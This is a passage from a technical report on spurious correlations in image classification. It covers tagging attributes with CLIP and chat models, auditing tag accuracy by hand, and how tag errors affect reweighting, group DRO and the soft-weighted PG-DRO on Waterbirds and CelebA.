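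CLIP's main advantage is speed. Based on the running times given earlier, it is about 36 times faster than the semi-supervised tagger on Waterbirds and 9 times faster on CelebA. Ghosal and Li ran this comparison on a machine with 16 processor cores and one Quadro RTX 5000 graphics card. CelebA has 34 times as many training images as Waterbirds but took CLIP only three times as long, which means much of the Waterbirds time must have gone to something other than encoding images. Nam and colleagues' method is slow partly because it splits the unlabelled images into parts and trains a new predictor to tag each one, so that no predictor tags images it trained on.

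A less demanding way to use labels is to keep the pretrained encoder fixed and train only a small classifier on its features. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025), five simple classifiers on features from BLIP, another vision-language model, identified gender with 99.3% to 99.7% accuracy on AgeDB, a face dataset. The features can therefore contain almost all the information needed to identify gender. But these accuracies are averages on different photographs, so they do not show how much more accurate than prompts such a classifier would be on CelebA's blond men.

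### Multimodal chat models

A multimodal chat model takes an image and a written question and answers in words. Unlike CLIP with two prompts, it can answer that the attribute is unclear. The studies below, from 2025 and 2026, cover related attributes, but none gives tag accuracy by group for Waterbirds backgrounds or CelebA gender.

The closest measurement is in *EquiSteer* (2026), which compared the labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o with those of two human annotators on 600 generated images. GPT-4o could choose "uncertain". On gender and whether the person wore eyeglasses, it agreed with each annotator at least 97.8% of the time, slightly less than the 99–100% agreement between the annotators.

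For race, which had five categories, GPT-4o's labels matched one annotator's about 95% of the time and the other's 83–86%. The annotators agreed with each other only 79–80% of the time, and CLIP's labels matched theirs about 50–55%. *EquiSteer* concludes that GPT-4o can stand in for human labels. That seems reasonable for gender, but for race, GPT-4o's measured accuracy would differ by about 10 points depending on which annotator supplied the reference labels.

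*SpurLens* (2025) asked Qwen2-VL, an open model from Alibaba, whether the people in CelebA photographs had blond hair. The model answered correctly for more than 96% of blond men, a group on which ERM classifiers often score below 50%. This figure measures accuracy on the label, hair color, not on gender, the attribute to be tagged. It is relevant to tagging because a model that recognizes hair color well has less need to infer it from gender, and a model that recognizes gender well may likewise have less need to infer it from hair color.

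Vision-language models do worse on questions about finer details. On *FaceBench* (2025), a test of detailed facial attributes, GPT-4o scored 63.2% overall, Gemini 1.5 Pro 62.7% and a small Qwen2-VL model 57.2%. On questions about the surroundings, GPT-4o scored 53.6%, below the 61.8% of the much smaller DeepSeek-VL-7B. The overall scores mix multiple-choice accuracy with word overlap on open questions, so they are not tag accuracies. Newer models may do much better.

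Individual chat models can also favor or avoid certain labels. Girrbach and colleagues used three small models to label the gender of the people in three million image regions and combined the answers. One model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, rarely chose "mixed", so they added a fourth to improve the labels for that category. They warn that any single model's labels can reflect its own spurious correlations.

Setlur and colleagues had no public labels for drainage tubes in chest X-rays, so they used a chat model, GPT-4V, to tag 2,400 images. They expected the tags to be noisy and did not measure their accuracy. Instead, they report that an ERM classifier for collapsed lungs averaged 76.1% but scored only 51.8% in the worst tagged group. This gap suggests that the tags contain information about where the classifier fails, but it doesn't show how many tags are correct.

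### Auditing the tags by hand

A new dataset has no true group labels to compare the tags with, so someone has to label a sample of images by hand. They draw the sample from each tagged group separately to include enough images from the rare groups.

If CLIP tagged exactly 97.1% of each gender correctly among the blond faces in CelebA, it would tag 2,011 people as men, 1,347 of them correctly, and 22,256 as women, 40 of them wrongly. An auditor would know only the size of each tagged group. They would draw 400 images at random from each group, shuffle them together, hide the tags and label the gender in each image.

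Say that 268 of the 400 people tagged as men turn out to be men. The estimated purity $\hat p$ is 67%. A 95% confidence interval that also works for small counts is the Wilson interval, with $n$ the sample size and $z = 1.96$:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

This gives 62% to 71%. With only 100 images and the same proportion, it would be 57% to 75%.

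Recall needs both samples, since the missing men are among the people tagged as women. If $N_1$ people are tagged as men with purity $P_1$, and $N_2$ as women with purity $P_2$, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{P_1 N_1}{P_1 N_1 + (1-P_2)\,N_2}$$

Suppose the auditor finds one man among the 400 sampled people tagged as women. That is 0.25%, or about 56 men among everyone tagged as women, which gives a recall of 96%. But the Wilson interval for one in 400 runs from 0.04% to 1.4%, or about 10 to 312 men. Combined with the uncertainty in purity, this means recall could be anywhere from about 80% to 99%.

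The auditor's mistakes can change estimated recall a lot. If the auditor mislabeled eight women in the second sample as men, they would count nine men instead of one, and estimated recall would drop to 73%. A second person should therefore check every image whose hand label contradicts its tag. There are few such images in the group where mistakes matter most.

Sampling works less well on a small dataset. In the Waterbirds example above, CLIP tags 65 waterbirds as on land and 1,048 as on water. Labelling all 65 gives their purity with no sampling error. But if a sample of 200 from the 1,048 contained two birds on land, recall could be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Labelling the background of all 1,113 waterbirds would remove this uncertainty, and takes about an hour and a half at five seconds an image.

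For larger datasets, the method in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) can give a more precise estimate from the same number of hand labels. It audits classifiers when the true outcome is known for only a few cases. It trains a model on those cases to predict the missing outcomes, then averages the predictions over all the unlabelled cases in each group. In a tag audit, the missing outcome is the true attribute, and the margin is an obvious predictor of it. If nearly all the errors in the hand-labelled sample have small margins, counting the small margins in the full dataset helps to narrow the estimate of the error rate. The gain depends on how well the margin predicts errors.

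Two recent studies show ways to check a human annotator's reliability. For *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025), an author who had not worked on the automatic labelling judged 1,040 attribute values that a vision-language model had assigned to generated images of objects, and accepted 960 (92.3%). About 5% of the items had deliberately wrong values to test whether the annotator was paying attention. In *Describe, Don't Decide* (2026), one author answered 120 questions from the images alone, without seeing the reference labels or the model's answers. Twelve of the questions appeared twice, and the answers matched every time. Answering from the image is safer for a tag audit, because a person who sees a proposed tag may be inclined to accept it.

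### Ambiguous images and wrong reference labels

The auditor should be able to answer "both", "neither" or "cannot tell". Purity then becomes a range. Suppose that of the 65 waterbirds tagged as on land, the auditor marks 44 as land, 15 as water and six as both. Purity is 68% if the six marked as both count as errors and 77% if they count as correct. A wide range means the attribute needs a better definition before anyone adjusts the prompts.

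Published accuracies rarely account for images whose reference label doesn't match the visible background. In Waterbirds, the label is the scene category of the original background photograph, regardless of what is visible behind the bird. A lake photograph that shows mostly trees is therefore labeled water, and tagging it as land counts as an error.

Other reference labels contain plain errors. In the blind check for *Describe, Don't Decide*, the human answers matched the reference labels on only 105 of 120 questions, although the method's estimated benefit hardly changed (11.0% with the human answers and 10.5% with the reference labels). *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) corrected the labels of ImageNet images and rescored a range of models. Three multimodal chat models gained 5 to 6 points of accuracy, while the strongest models trained on labelled images gained less than one.

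One explanation is that models trained on a dataset's labels also learn the errors in those labels. If the same happens with attribute labels, errors in the reference labels will make CLIP look worse than a tagger trained on those labels.

Wrong class labels also put images in the wrong group, since a group depends on the label as well as the attribute. *SpurLens* notes that CelebA's annotations are noisy, and that where Qwen2-VL disagreed with them about blond hair, people often could not tell the true color either. A dark-haired man labelled blond is grouped with the blond men even when his gender tag is right. That group has only 1,387 training images, so it is worth having the auditor record hair color as well as gender.

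## Training with hard tags by reweighting or group DRO

A hard tag assigns an image entirely to one pseudo group, however small the tag's margin. Reweighting and group DRO then treat the pseudo groups as the true groups.

The table shows the groups that CLIP's tags produce on Waterbirds, calculated from the accuracies that Ghosal and Li measured. The weights are the usual $n/n_g$, computed from tagged counts because the true counts are unknown in practice.

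| Pseudo group | Images | True members | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,425 | 3,404 | 1.4 |
| Landbird on water | 257 | 163 | 18.7 |
| Waterbird on land | 65 | 47 | 73.8 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,048 | 1,039 | 4.6 |

With true groups, a waterbird on land would have a weight of 86 and a landbird on water a weight of 26. The tags overcount both rare groups, which lowers their weights and gives some of that weight to images from other groups. The nine waterbirds on land that CLIP mistagged lose the most weight, since each gets only 4.6.

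### Weighting by size and difficulty

Inverse-frequency weights ignore how hard a group is. Jiang and colleagues therefore add a factor for difficulty:

$$\hat w_g \propto \frac{1}{N_g}\exp\left[\eta\,(1-\bar p_g)\right]$$

Here $N_g$ is the number of images in the pseudo group and $\bar p_g$ is the average probability that the classifier gives to their correct labels. With $\eta = 0$ the formula reduces to inverse frequency. The next step divides each weight by the total for its class, so that waterbirds and landbirds count equally:

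$$\hat w_g \leftarrow \frac{\hat w_g}{\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{class of } g} \hat w_k N_k}$$

Because the classifier changes as it learns, they recompute the weights for every batch and smooth them with $w_g \leftarrow 0.7\,w_g + 0.3\,\hat w_g$.

Suppose the classifier gives the correct label an average probability of 0.6 on waterbirds tagged as on land and 0.9 on waterbirds tagged as on water. With $\eta = 5$, the difficulty factors are $e^{2} \approx 7.4$ and $e^{0.5} \approx 1.6$. The images tagged as on land carry 82% of the waterbirds' total weight, compared with 50% under plain balancing and 95% with $\eta = 10$. Jiang and colleagues got good results with $\eta$ between 5 and 10, and found that very large values can do harm.

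Both CLIP encoders stay fixed, and training updates only a few vectors that replace words in the label prompts. The loss weights would work equally well with any classifier that has a loss for each image.

### Group DRO's alternating updates

Group DRO also starts from the pseudo groups but lets the losses set the weights. Setlur and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both use the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues described earlier. It starts with equal group weights $q_g$, then alternates between updating them from the group losses $\ell_g$ and taking a weighted gradient step on the classifier. With a step size $\eta_q$, the weight update is

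$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta_q \ell_g}}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}\,e^{\eta_q \ell_{g'}}}$$

The invented losses from the start of this report were 0.05 on landbirds on land, 0.40 on landbirds on water, 0.70 on waterbirds on land and 0.10 on waterbirds on water. With $\eta_q = 1$, one update raises the weight of waterbirds on land from 25% to 36%. If the losses stayed the same, ten updates would raise it to 95%. In real training, the loss on that group falls as its weight grows, and the weight then moves to whichever group now has the highest loss.

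Wrong tags weaken this signal without reversing it. With the tagged groups in the table above, the average loss would be 0.53 instead of 0.70 on "waterbird on land" and 0.27 instead of 0.40 on "landbird on water". "Waterbird on land" would still have the highest loss, and its weight would reach 91% after ten updates.

An older version of the algorithm put all the weight on the worst group at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues sometimes found unstable. The version that shifts weight gradually adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, because small groups are easier to memorize and so their training loss understates their test loss. On Waterbirds this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% at the best setting, $C = 2$. The added term is then 0.27 for the true group of 56 and 0.25 for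 the tagged group of 65, so tag errors hardly change it.

Fixed weights and group DRO can give very different results when the smallest group is not the hardest. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with negation words as the spurious attribute, Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 64.8% with fixed weights, 66.4% with ERM and 77.7% with group DRO. Setlur and colleagues warn of the same problem in their chest X-rays, where the tagged group with the lowest accuracy isn't the smallest. Group DRO on GPT-4V's tags raised accuracy in that group from 51.8% to 68.6%, although the same tags also defined the test groups.

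### Results with tags and with true groups

The table compares worst-group accuracies. Setlur and colleagues train a linear classifier on fixed CLIP features, Kim and colleagues train a whole ResNet-50, and Jiang and colleagues tune prompts for a ViT-L/14 with their own weighting.

| Study | Dataset | Ordinary training | CLIP's tags | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setlur and colleagues | Waterbirds | 70.71% | 91.05% | 93.23% |
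| | CelebA | 54.84% | 88.05% | 90.79% |
| Kim and colleagues | Waterbirds | 62.6% | 90.7% | 89.9% |
| | CelebA | 47.7% | 90.4% | 90.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Waterbirds | 58.4% | 86.5% | 87.1% |
| | CelebA | 23.9% | 88.4% | 88.3% |
| | MetaShift | 90.8% | 93.8% | 92.3% |

Training with tags gives nearly all of the benefit of training with true groups. The largest shortfall is 2.7 points, in an experiment where the gain over ordinary training was 33 points. Average accuracy falls by about as much with tags as with true groups. In Setlur and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment, it was 98.8% with ERM, 94.3% with tags and 94.4% with true groups.

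The tags did slightly better than the true groups in four of the seven rows. Kim and colleagues suggest that errors in the official annotations could explain the two rows from their paper. Chance alone could explain both, since they report a spread of ±1.3 points around the 89.9% and ±1.5 around the 90.0%. They also took the figures for true groups from another paper rather than running that training themselves, and Sagawa and colleagues had already reached 91.4% on Waterbirds with true groups. Jiang and colleagues' MetaShift scores match 61 and 60 correct images out of 65, so the difference there may be a single photograph.

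The training set-up matters more than whether the model is trained with tags or true groups. Group DRO with true groups and a fixed ViT-L/14 scored 87.4% on Waterbirds for Jiang and colleagues, 90.8% in *Project-Probe-Aggregate* and 93.23% for Setlur and colleagues.

Kim and colleagues also varied how many training images break the usual pairing, using two-class and ten-class versions of MetaShift. A smaller $p$ means that fewer images break the pairing, so the correlation is stronger.

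| Classes | $p$ | Ordinary training | Keyword tags | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 50.0% | 74.5% | 77.8% |
| | 6% | 47.9% | 69.9% | 70.6% |
| | 1% | 37.5% | 51.6% | 52.6% |
| 10 | 12% | 68.6% | 70.1% | 68.8% |
| | 6% | 67.0% | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| | 1% | 63.2% | 65.2% | 66.3% |

With two classes and $p = 1\%$, even training with the true groups reaches only 52.6%, and training with the tags reaches one point less. At this $p$, the shortage of rare images is a much bigger problem than the tag errors, and better prompts would not fix that shortage.

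### Why wrong tags cost so little

Tagging errors harm training surprisingly little, even though more than a quarter of the images in the tagged "waterbird on land" group don't belong there. The harm depends on how much of the correlation between bird and background remains after balancing.

Plain balancing gives half of the waterbirds' total weight to those tagged as on land and half to those tagged as on water. The share of that weight that falls on true land backgrounds is therefore

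$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{47}{65}+\frac{9}{1048}\right) \approx 37\%$$

Among landbirds it is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{3404}{3425}+\frac{94}{257}\right) \approx 68\%$$

Before balancing, 5% of waterbirds and 95% of landbirds had land backgrounds. Balancing with the imperfect tags reduces this gap from 90 percentage points to about 31. With perfect tags, both shares would be 50%.

The classifier can still exploit the remaining correlation between background and bird type. A rule that uses only the background would be right on 66% of the weighted training data, compared with 95% before balancing and 50% with perfect tags. But the background is now weak evidence. A land background is 19 times as common behind a landbird as behind a waterbird in the original data, but less than twice as common after balancing, so a clearly visible bird easily outweighs it. The remaining risk is mostly in images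 where the bird is hard to identify.

In the earlier least-squares example, with the original correlation and $\sigma = 1$, the best linear prediction put a weight of 0.16 on the bird and 0.76 on the background. With a gap of 31 points, the weights become about 0.47 and 0.17. The prediction for a typical waterbird on land moves from $-0.60$ to $+0.31$, so the bird is now classified correctly.

The same example gives a rough estimate of how much tag errors reduce worst-group accuracy. If $\sigma$ is about 0.67, perfect tags give 93.2%, the same figure that Setlur and colleagues reached with true groups. The measured tag errors lower this to about 90%, close to their actual 91.05%. We shouldn't read much into this agreement, because the example also predicts about 5% for ordinary training, where they measured 70.71%. Real CLIP features evidently depend less on the background than the example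 assumes.

On CelebA, if CLIP tagged exactly 97.1% of every group correctly, balancing would raise the share of men among blond faces from 6% to about 34%. The difference in that share between blond and non-blond faces would shrink from 43 percentage points to 16.

Group DRO can do better than this because it can weight the groups unequally. Suppose it makes the average loss the same on the two tagged groups of waterbirds. One group is 72% land and the other is 1% land, so in principle their averages can be equal only if the *true* land and water groups also have equal losses, despite the wrong tags. The difficulty factor of Jiang and colleagues works in the same direction. When the images tagged as on land carry 82% of the waterbirds' weight, the true share of land rises from 37% to 59%.

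This argument assumes that the mistagged images are about as hard as the others in their true group. Some tag errors may do even less harm than the argument implies. If CLIP tags a lake photograph as land because it shows mostly trees, the background probably looks like land to the classifier too, so a waterbird in that photograph is a useful example of a waterbird on land. Errors are worse when the bird causes the wrong tag, because they take weight away from the images that break the correlation.

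Jiang and colleagues' Waterbirds result is harder to explain. Their worst-group tag accuracy was only 72.0%, yet using true groups improved the classifier by just 0.6 points. If the 72.0% applied to the waterbirds on water in the training set, about 296 of them would be tagged as land, along with the 56 that are actually on land. Plain balancing would then raise the share of land among waterbirds only from 5% to 8%. Even with perfect tags for landbirds, the two classes' shares of land would still differ by 42 points. The difficulty factor could narrow this gap further, since the correlation disappears whenever both classes have the same share of land, even if that share is far from half. Many of the errors may also be ambiguous scenes, or, as noted earlier, the 72.0% may describe other images.

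### Setlur and colleagues' error bound

Setlur and colleagues offer a theoretical guarantee for training on tags. Their Theorem 5.1 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{worst-group error} \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{\log(CK/\delta)}{n}} \;+\; \text{tagging error}$$

Here $C$ measures the complexity of the classifier family, $K$ is the number of groups, $n$ is the number of training images, and $\lesssim$ hides constant factors. The first term represents the error of group DRO with true groups, and the second represents the added error from using tags instead. If the bound held, each additional percentage point of tagging accuracy would improve the guarantee by about one point.

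The proof starts by comparing the loss on a true group with the loss on the pseudo group of the same name. These losses can differ because the tagger missed some true members and included some images that don't belong. The proof therefore adds the share of true members missed (one minus recall) and the share of the pseudo group that doesn't belong (one minus purity). The proof is sound up to this point, but it then replaces these within-group shares with the tagger's average error over all images.

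That replacement is unsafe for a rare group. CLIP's average tagging error on the Waterbirds training set is 3.0%, but it misses 16% of the waterbirds on land, and 28% of the images its tags place in that group belong to other groups. These two rates sum to 44%. For landbirds on water, they sum to 48%.

The tagger that uses only the bird type shows that this gap in the proof matters. Its pseudo groups are just the two classes, so they give group DRO no information about the background. In the least-squares example with $\sigma = 1$ and unlimited data, the resulting classifier would get almost every waterbird on land wrong, while one trained on the true groups would get 84% of them right. Because the tagger's average error is 5.0%, the theorem would imply that using its tags lowers accuracy by only a few points.

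The first term has a similar weakness because the proof uses the total number of images $n$, even though how well a classifier generalizes to one group depends on how many images that group has. With 56 images instead of 4,795, the square root is about nine times as large.

A corrected bound would use the recall and purity of each group. It would be safe but not very informative, because it would allow the tags to cause a drop of up to 48 points when the measured drop is about two. Calculating the remaining correlation explains the results better, though it doesn't provide a guarantee.

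### Training on worse labels

Several experiments show how inaccurate the attribute labels can be before training fails. Jiang and colleagues changed only the source of these labels, keeping their training method and settings fixed.

| Source of labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means clusters | 47.8% | 83.9% | 92.3% |
| ERM mistakes | 63.2% | 55.6% | 91.6% |
| CLIP's tags | 86.5% | 88.4% | 93.8% |
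| True attribute | 87.1% | 88.3% | 92.3% |

On Waterbirds, the clusters did worse than ordinary prompt tuning, which uses no groups and scored 58.4%. Balancing groups that don't follow the background can evidently hurt performance. On MetaShift, the source of the labels hardly mattered. The clusters did as well as the true attribute despite a worst-group tag accuracy of 13.3%, so good results on this version of MetaShift are little evidence of good tags.

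Tags can also be accurate for the wrong attribute. In an experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wears lipstick and added four attributes that were not supposed to matter: eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face. Together with the label, these five attributes make 64 groups. Group DRO reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when it used gender. ERM with the same strong penalty on large weights reached 37.8%.

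A related attribute can therefore provide most of the benefit. Few men wear lipstick, so the group of blond people without it should include nearly all the blond men (high recall) but also many women (low purity). The experiment does not show how much of the eight-point loss came from the lipstick attribute and how much from splitting the data into so many groups.

Kim and colleagues tested a meaningless keyword on CelebA by adding "face" to the keyword "man". Worst-group accuracy went from 90.4% to 90.0%, well within the spread. They argue that a meaningless keyword only splits the data at random and so cannot affect group DRO. But they kept the useful keyword "man", so the test shows only that adding a meaningless keyword to a useful one does little harm.

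Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) ran the missing test in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, training with entirely random attribute labels. Worst-group accuracy was 75.3% on Waterbirds and 68.5% on CelebA, almost the same as their ERM baseline (75.0% and 67.4%). This is expected, because a random split gives both halves of a class the same mix of backgrounds, so group DRO should not favor either half. Kim and colleagues are right that random groups do little damage, but relying on a meaningless keyword alone would also give no protection.

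When only some labels are random, the effect falls between these cases. If 10% of the Waterbirds images had random background labels, balancing would still cut the gap in land backgrounds from 90 points to 50. This fits the earlier finding from *Project-Probe-Aggregate* that a little random noise did not lower accuracy much.

*Project-Probe-Aggregate* infers groups without naming the attribute. It takes CLIP's image features, removes the directions that correspond to the class names, and trains a classifier on what remains. On Waterbirds, this classifier has less information about the bird, so it must rely more on the background. The method treats the images the classifier gets wrong as the rare groups. This found 80.4% of the worst group's members with a purity of 44.3%. JTT's procedure with the same encoder gave a similar recall (78.6%) but a purity of only 24.1%.

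The method then trains a linear classifier to predict the pseudo group instead of the class. During training it adds $\tau \ln \beta_g$ to each group's score, where $\beta_g$ is the group's share of the data and $\tau$ is close to 1. This lowers the score by 4.3 for the 65 images tagged "waterbird on land", but by only 0.3 for landbirds on land. The classifier has to learn higher scores for the rare group to make up the difference, and the adjustment is removed at test time. Adding up the weights of the groups in each class gives the final bird classifier. This training step needs only group labels, so it could also use text-based tags.

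With a CLIP ResNet-50, the inferred groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 84.3% on Waterbirds and 91.1% on CelebA, compared with 86.8% and 91.5% for the true groups. A purity of 44% thus lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 2.5 points.

Han and Zou argue that better robustness requires more precise groups. The published results that Zhao and colleagues compiled support this on only one dataset. Han and Zou's GIC scored 89.5% on CelebA, above JTT's 81.1%, but on Waterbirds it scored 86.3% and JTT 86.7%. The methods differ both in how they train and in how they infer groups, so these scores don't isolate the effect of group precision. In Jiang and colleagues' controlled comparison, though, the most accurate tags gave the best classifier on both datasets.

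### Mining labels with a diffusion model

Zhao and colleagues use a diffusion model to find the spurious attribute, so nobody has to name it. Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise. Their model learns to rebuild each training image from a short list of "concepts", each of which should capture one property, such as gender.

The method then trains a deliberately simple classifier on the concepts and keeps the images in each class that the classifier labels most confidently. In these images, the spurious attribute is likely to agree with the label. A concept gets a high score if its average value on these images strongly affects the classifier's decision. The method selects the concepts that score highly in both classes, combines them into one number per image, and applies a threshold to get a pseudo attribute label.

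The second stage trains two sets of prompts for a fixed image encoder, one to predict the class and one to predict the mined attribute. Each branch removes from its features the directions that the other branch's classifier uses, and both branches are trained with group DRO. The table shows this stage's worst-group accuracy when it uses different attribute labels. In Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, color is the spurious attribute.

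| Dataset | Random labels | Mined labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 75.3% | 83.3% | 90.4% |
| CelebA | 68.5% | 88.7% | 89.8% |
| Colored MNIST | 0.0% | 88.4% | 92.8% |

On CelebA, the mined labels did nearly as well as the true ones, although they correctly marked only 50.3% of the blond men in the training set. They marked only 1.3% of blond women as men, so about 70% of the images in the "blond man" group were correctly labeled. By the same calculation as before, balancing with these labels would leave a gap of about 17 points in the share of men, almost the same as with 97.1% accurate tags. Missing half of a rare group affects the correlation less than adding many wrongly tagged images to the group, though it leaves fewer heavily weighted images to learn from.

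On Waterbirds, replacing the true groups with the mined labels lowers the score by seven points, compared with about two for text tags in Setlur and colleagues' experiment. The complete method reaches 90.8%, but only by adding groups from XRM, another method that infers groups from a classifier's behavior. Group DRO scored 86.3% with the XRM groups alone and 85.6% with the mined labels alone. The diffusion model is therefore most useful when nobody knows which attribute to name. If someone can name it, CLIP's tags are simpler to get and, on Waterbirds, give results closer to those from the true groups.

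## Using tag probabilities as soft weights

Hard tags don't distinguish an image tagged as land by a narrow margin from one that clearly shows a forest. Ghosal and Li's probabilistic group DRO (PG-DRO) preserves this difference by splitting each training image's weight between the two groups of its class in proportion to its tag probabilities.

### The PG-DRO objective

Each image $i$ gets a membership vector with one entry per group:

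$$Q_{ig} = \begin{cases} p(a \mid x_i) & \text{if } g = (y_i, a) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The waterbird photograph from earlier has entries of 0.88 and 0.12 for the two waterbird groups and zero for both landbird groups. Adding up a group's entries over all the images gives its effective size, $\tilde n_g = \sum_i Q_{ig}$. PG-DRO then looks for the classifier that solves

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \left\{ \frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_i Q_{ig}\,\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}} \right\}$$

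The first term is the group's average loss, with each image weighted by its membership. The second is the adjustment for small groups that Sagawa and colleagues used, with the effective size in place of the number of images. If every probability is 0 or 1, the two sizes are equal and the formula is the same as group DRO's.

Three invented waterbirds show how this works.

| Background | Land probability | Loss | Share of the land group's weight, soft | Share, hard |
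|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 0.88 | 0.90 | 67.7% | 100% |
| Wooded lake shore | 0.40 | 0.40 | 30.8% | 0% |
| Open sea | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.5% | 0% |

The effective sizes are 1.30 for land and 1.70 for water. The group losses, before the adjustment, are

$$\text{land: } \frac{0.88(0.90) + 0.40(0.40) + 0.02(0.10)}{1.30} = 0.73$$

$$\text{water: } \frac{0.12(0.90) + 0.60(0.40) + 0.98(0.10)}{1.70} = 0.26$$

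With $C = 0.1$, the adjustment adds 0.09 to the land group and 0.08 to the water group. Hard tags would give losses of 0.90 for land and 0.25 for water. Land is the worst group either way, but with hard tags only the forest picture affects the next training step, while soft tags give the lake shore picture nearly a third of the weight.

On Waterbirds, Ghosal and Li found that setting the adjustment to $C = 2$ gave a worst-group accuracy 5.1 points higher than $C = 0$, close to the 5.9 points that Sagawa and colleagues gained from the adjustment with ordinary group DRO. If $C$ is too large, the classifier can underfit the large groups. In Ghosal and Li's experiments with trained taggers, the best value was between 1 and 4, depending on the dataset and the number of labelled images.

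### Hard and soft tags compared

Ghosal and Li trained a ResNet-50 using hard and soft versions of the tags from CLIP and from the trained taggers described earlier. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the hard result first.

| Tagger | Labelled images | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | validation set | 88.0%, 91.0% | 88.6%, 90.0% |
| Supervised | 5% of it | 87.5%, 89.2% | 87.5%, 89.4% |
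| Semi-supervised | validation set | 89.0%, 91.0% | 89.8%, 89.8% |
| Semi-supervised | 5% of it | 87.1%, 89.2% | 86.7%, 87.8% |
| CLIP | none | 87.6%, 89.4% | 87.8%, 88.8% |

With CLIP's tags, soft weights gained 1.8 points on Waterbirds and 1.0 on CelebA. This left them 1.3 points behind Group DRO with true groups on Waterbirds (90.7%) and level with it on CelebA (88.7%).

These gains are small compared with the variation between runs. The soft CLIP results are averages over three random seeds, with spreads of ±0.6 on Waterbirds and ±0.9 on CelebA. The paper gives no spread for the hard CLIP results, but if they varied as much, a 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from 0.4 to 3.2 points on Waterbirds and from −1.0 to 3.0 on CelebA. A one-point gain on CelebA's worst group means about two more photographs classified correctly.

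The whole table is better evidence than its last row. Soft weights did better than hard labels in nine of the ten comparisons and tied in the other, with an average gain of 2.1 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 on CelebA. But the ten results share the same training and test images. The hard-label results in the semi-supervised rows are also those Nam and colleagues published for SSA, so some of the gain in those rows could come from differences in training.

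In Ghosal and Li's results, PG-DRO with CLIP's tags outperforms PG-DRO with a tagger trained on labelled images only on Waterbirds, and only when that tagger is trained on 5% of the validation set (89.4% to 89.2%). On CelebA, the 5% tagger does better than CLIP (89.4% to 88.8%), and the tagger trained on the full validation set does better than CLIP on both datasets. Ghosal and Li nevertheless write that CLIP's tags outperform the supervised tagger's on both.

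### Ambiguous images and unsure taggers

CLIP can assign a land probability of 0.5 because the picture shows both a lake and a forest, or because it failed to recognize a plainly visible forest. Ghosal and Li use both cases to motivate soft weights. They show Waterbirds photographs with both land and water behind the bird, but their synthetic experiment is about uncertainty in the tagger's predictions.

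That experiment has 4,000 points, and the label matches the attribute in 95% of them. Each point has two coordinates. One is the label (+1 or −1) plus noise with variance 0.5, and the other is the attribute (+1 or −1) plus noise with variance 0.05. A small network learned to predict the attribute from 100 points labelled with it. Group DRO then trained a classifier on the network's hard predictions, and PG-DRO trained one on its soft predictions. PG-DRO's classifier relied more on the label coordinate than group DRO's did and had higher worst-group accuracy.

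Almost none of these points are ambiguous, because the attribute values are so far apart that a cut at zero would misclassify only about four points in a million. The errors come from the predictor, whose predictions for the rare groups were often uncertain. If its 100 training points had the same 95% split, only about five came from those groups. The experiment therefore supports soft weights when a tagger's predictions are uncertain, at least when the uncertainty falls on the points it is likely to mistag.

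*Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation for Uncertainty-aware Pseudo-Labeling of Object Detection Datasets* (October 2026) separates the two cases by asking several people to label each object. In one example, annotators split evenly between "bench" and "couch" for a train seat, so a mixed prediction is correct. In another, Grounding DINO, which detects objects from text descriptions, rated a supermarket apple as more likely to be background. The apple wasn't ambiguous, and the paper's method recovered a high probability for it by using similar objects that the detector had recognized more confidently. The same check works for tags if a few people label the images with middling probabilities. Disagreement among them means the image is ambiguous, while a unanimous answer such as "land" means the uncertainty comes from CLIP.

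The distinction affects whether soft weights give the right group losses. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) studies the same problem in lending, where an auditor must compare approval rates by race without knowing any applicant's race. In one example, two neighborhoods have 100 applicants each. One race makes up 70 of the applicants in the rich neighborhood and 30 in the poor one, and the lender approves everyone in the rich neighborhood and nobody in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points. Assigning all applicants to their neighborhood's majority race gives a gap of 100 points. Weighting each applicant by their neighborhood's racial shares gives the correct gap of 40 points.

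Soft weights work here because approval depends only on the neighborhood, which is also the source of the probabilities. In general, Chen and colleagues show that with correct probabilities and plenty of data, the error in a soft group average is

$$-\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Cov}(\mathbb{1}[a],\, \ell \mid m)\right]}{P(a)}$$

written here for tagging, with the attribute value $a$ in place of race, the loss $\ell$ in place of approval and the margin $m$ in place of the neighborhood. The error is zero if images with the same margin have the same expected loss whatever their true background.

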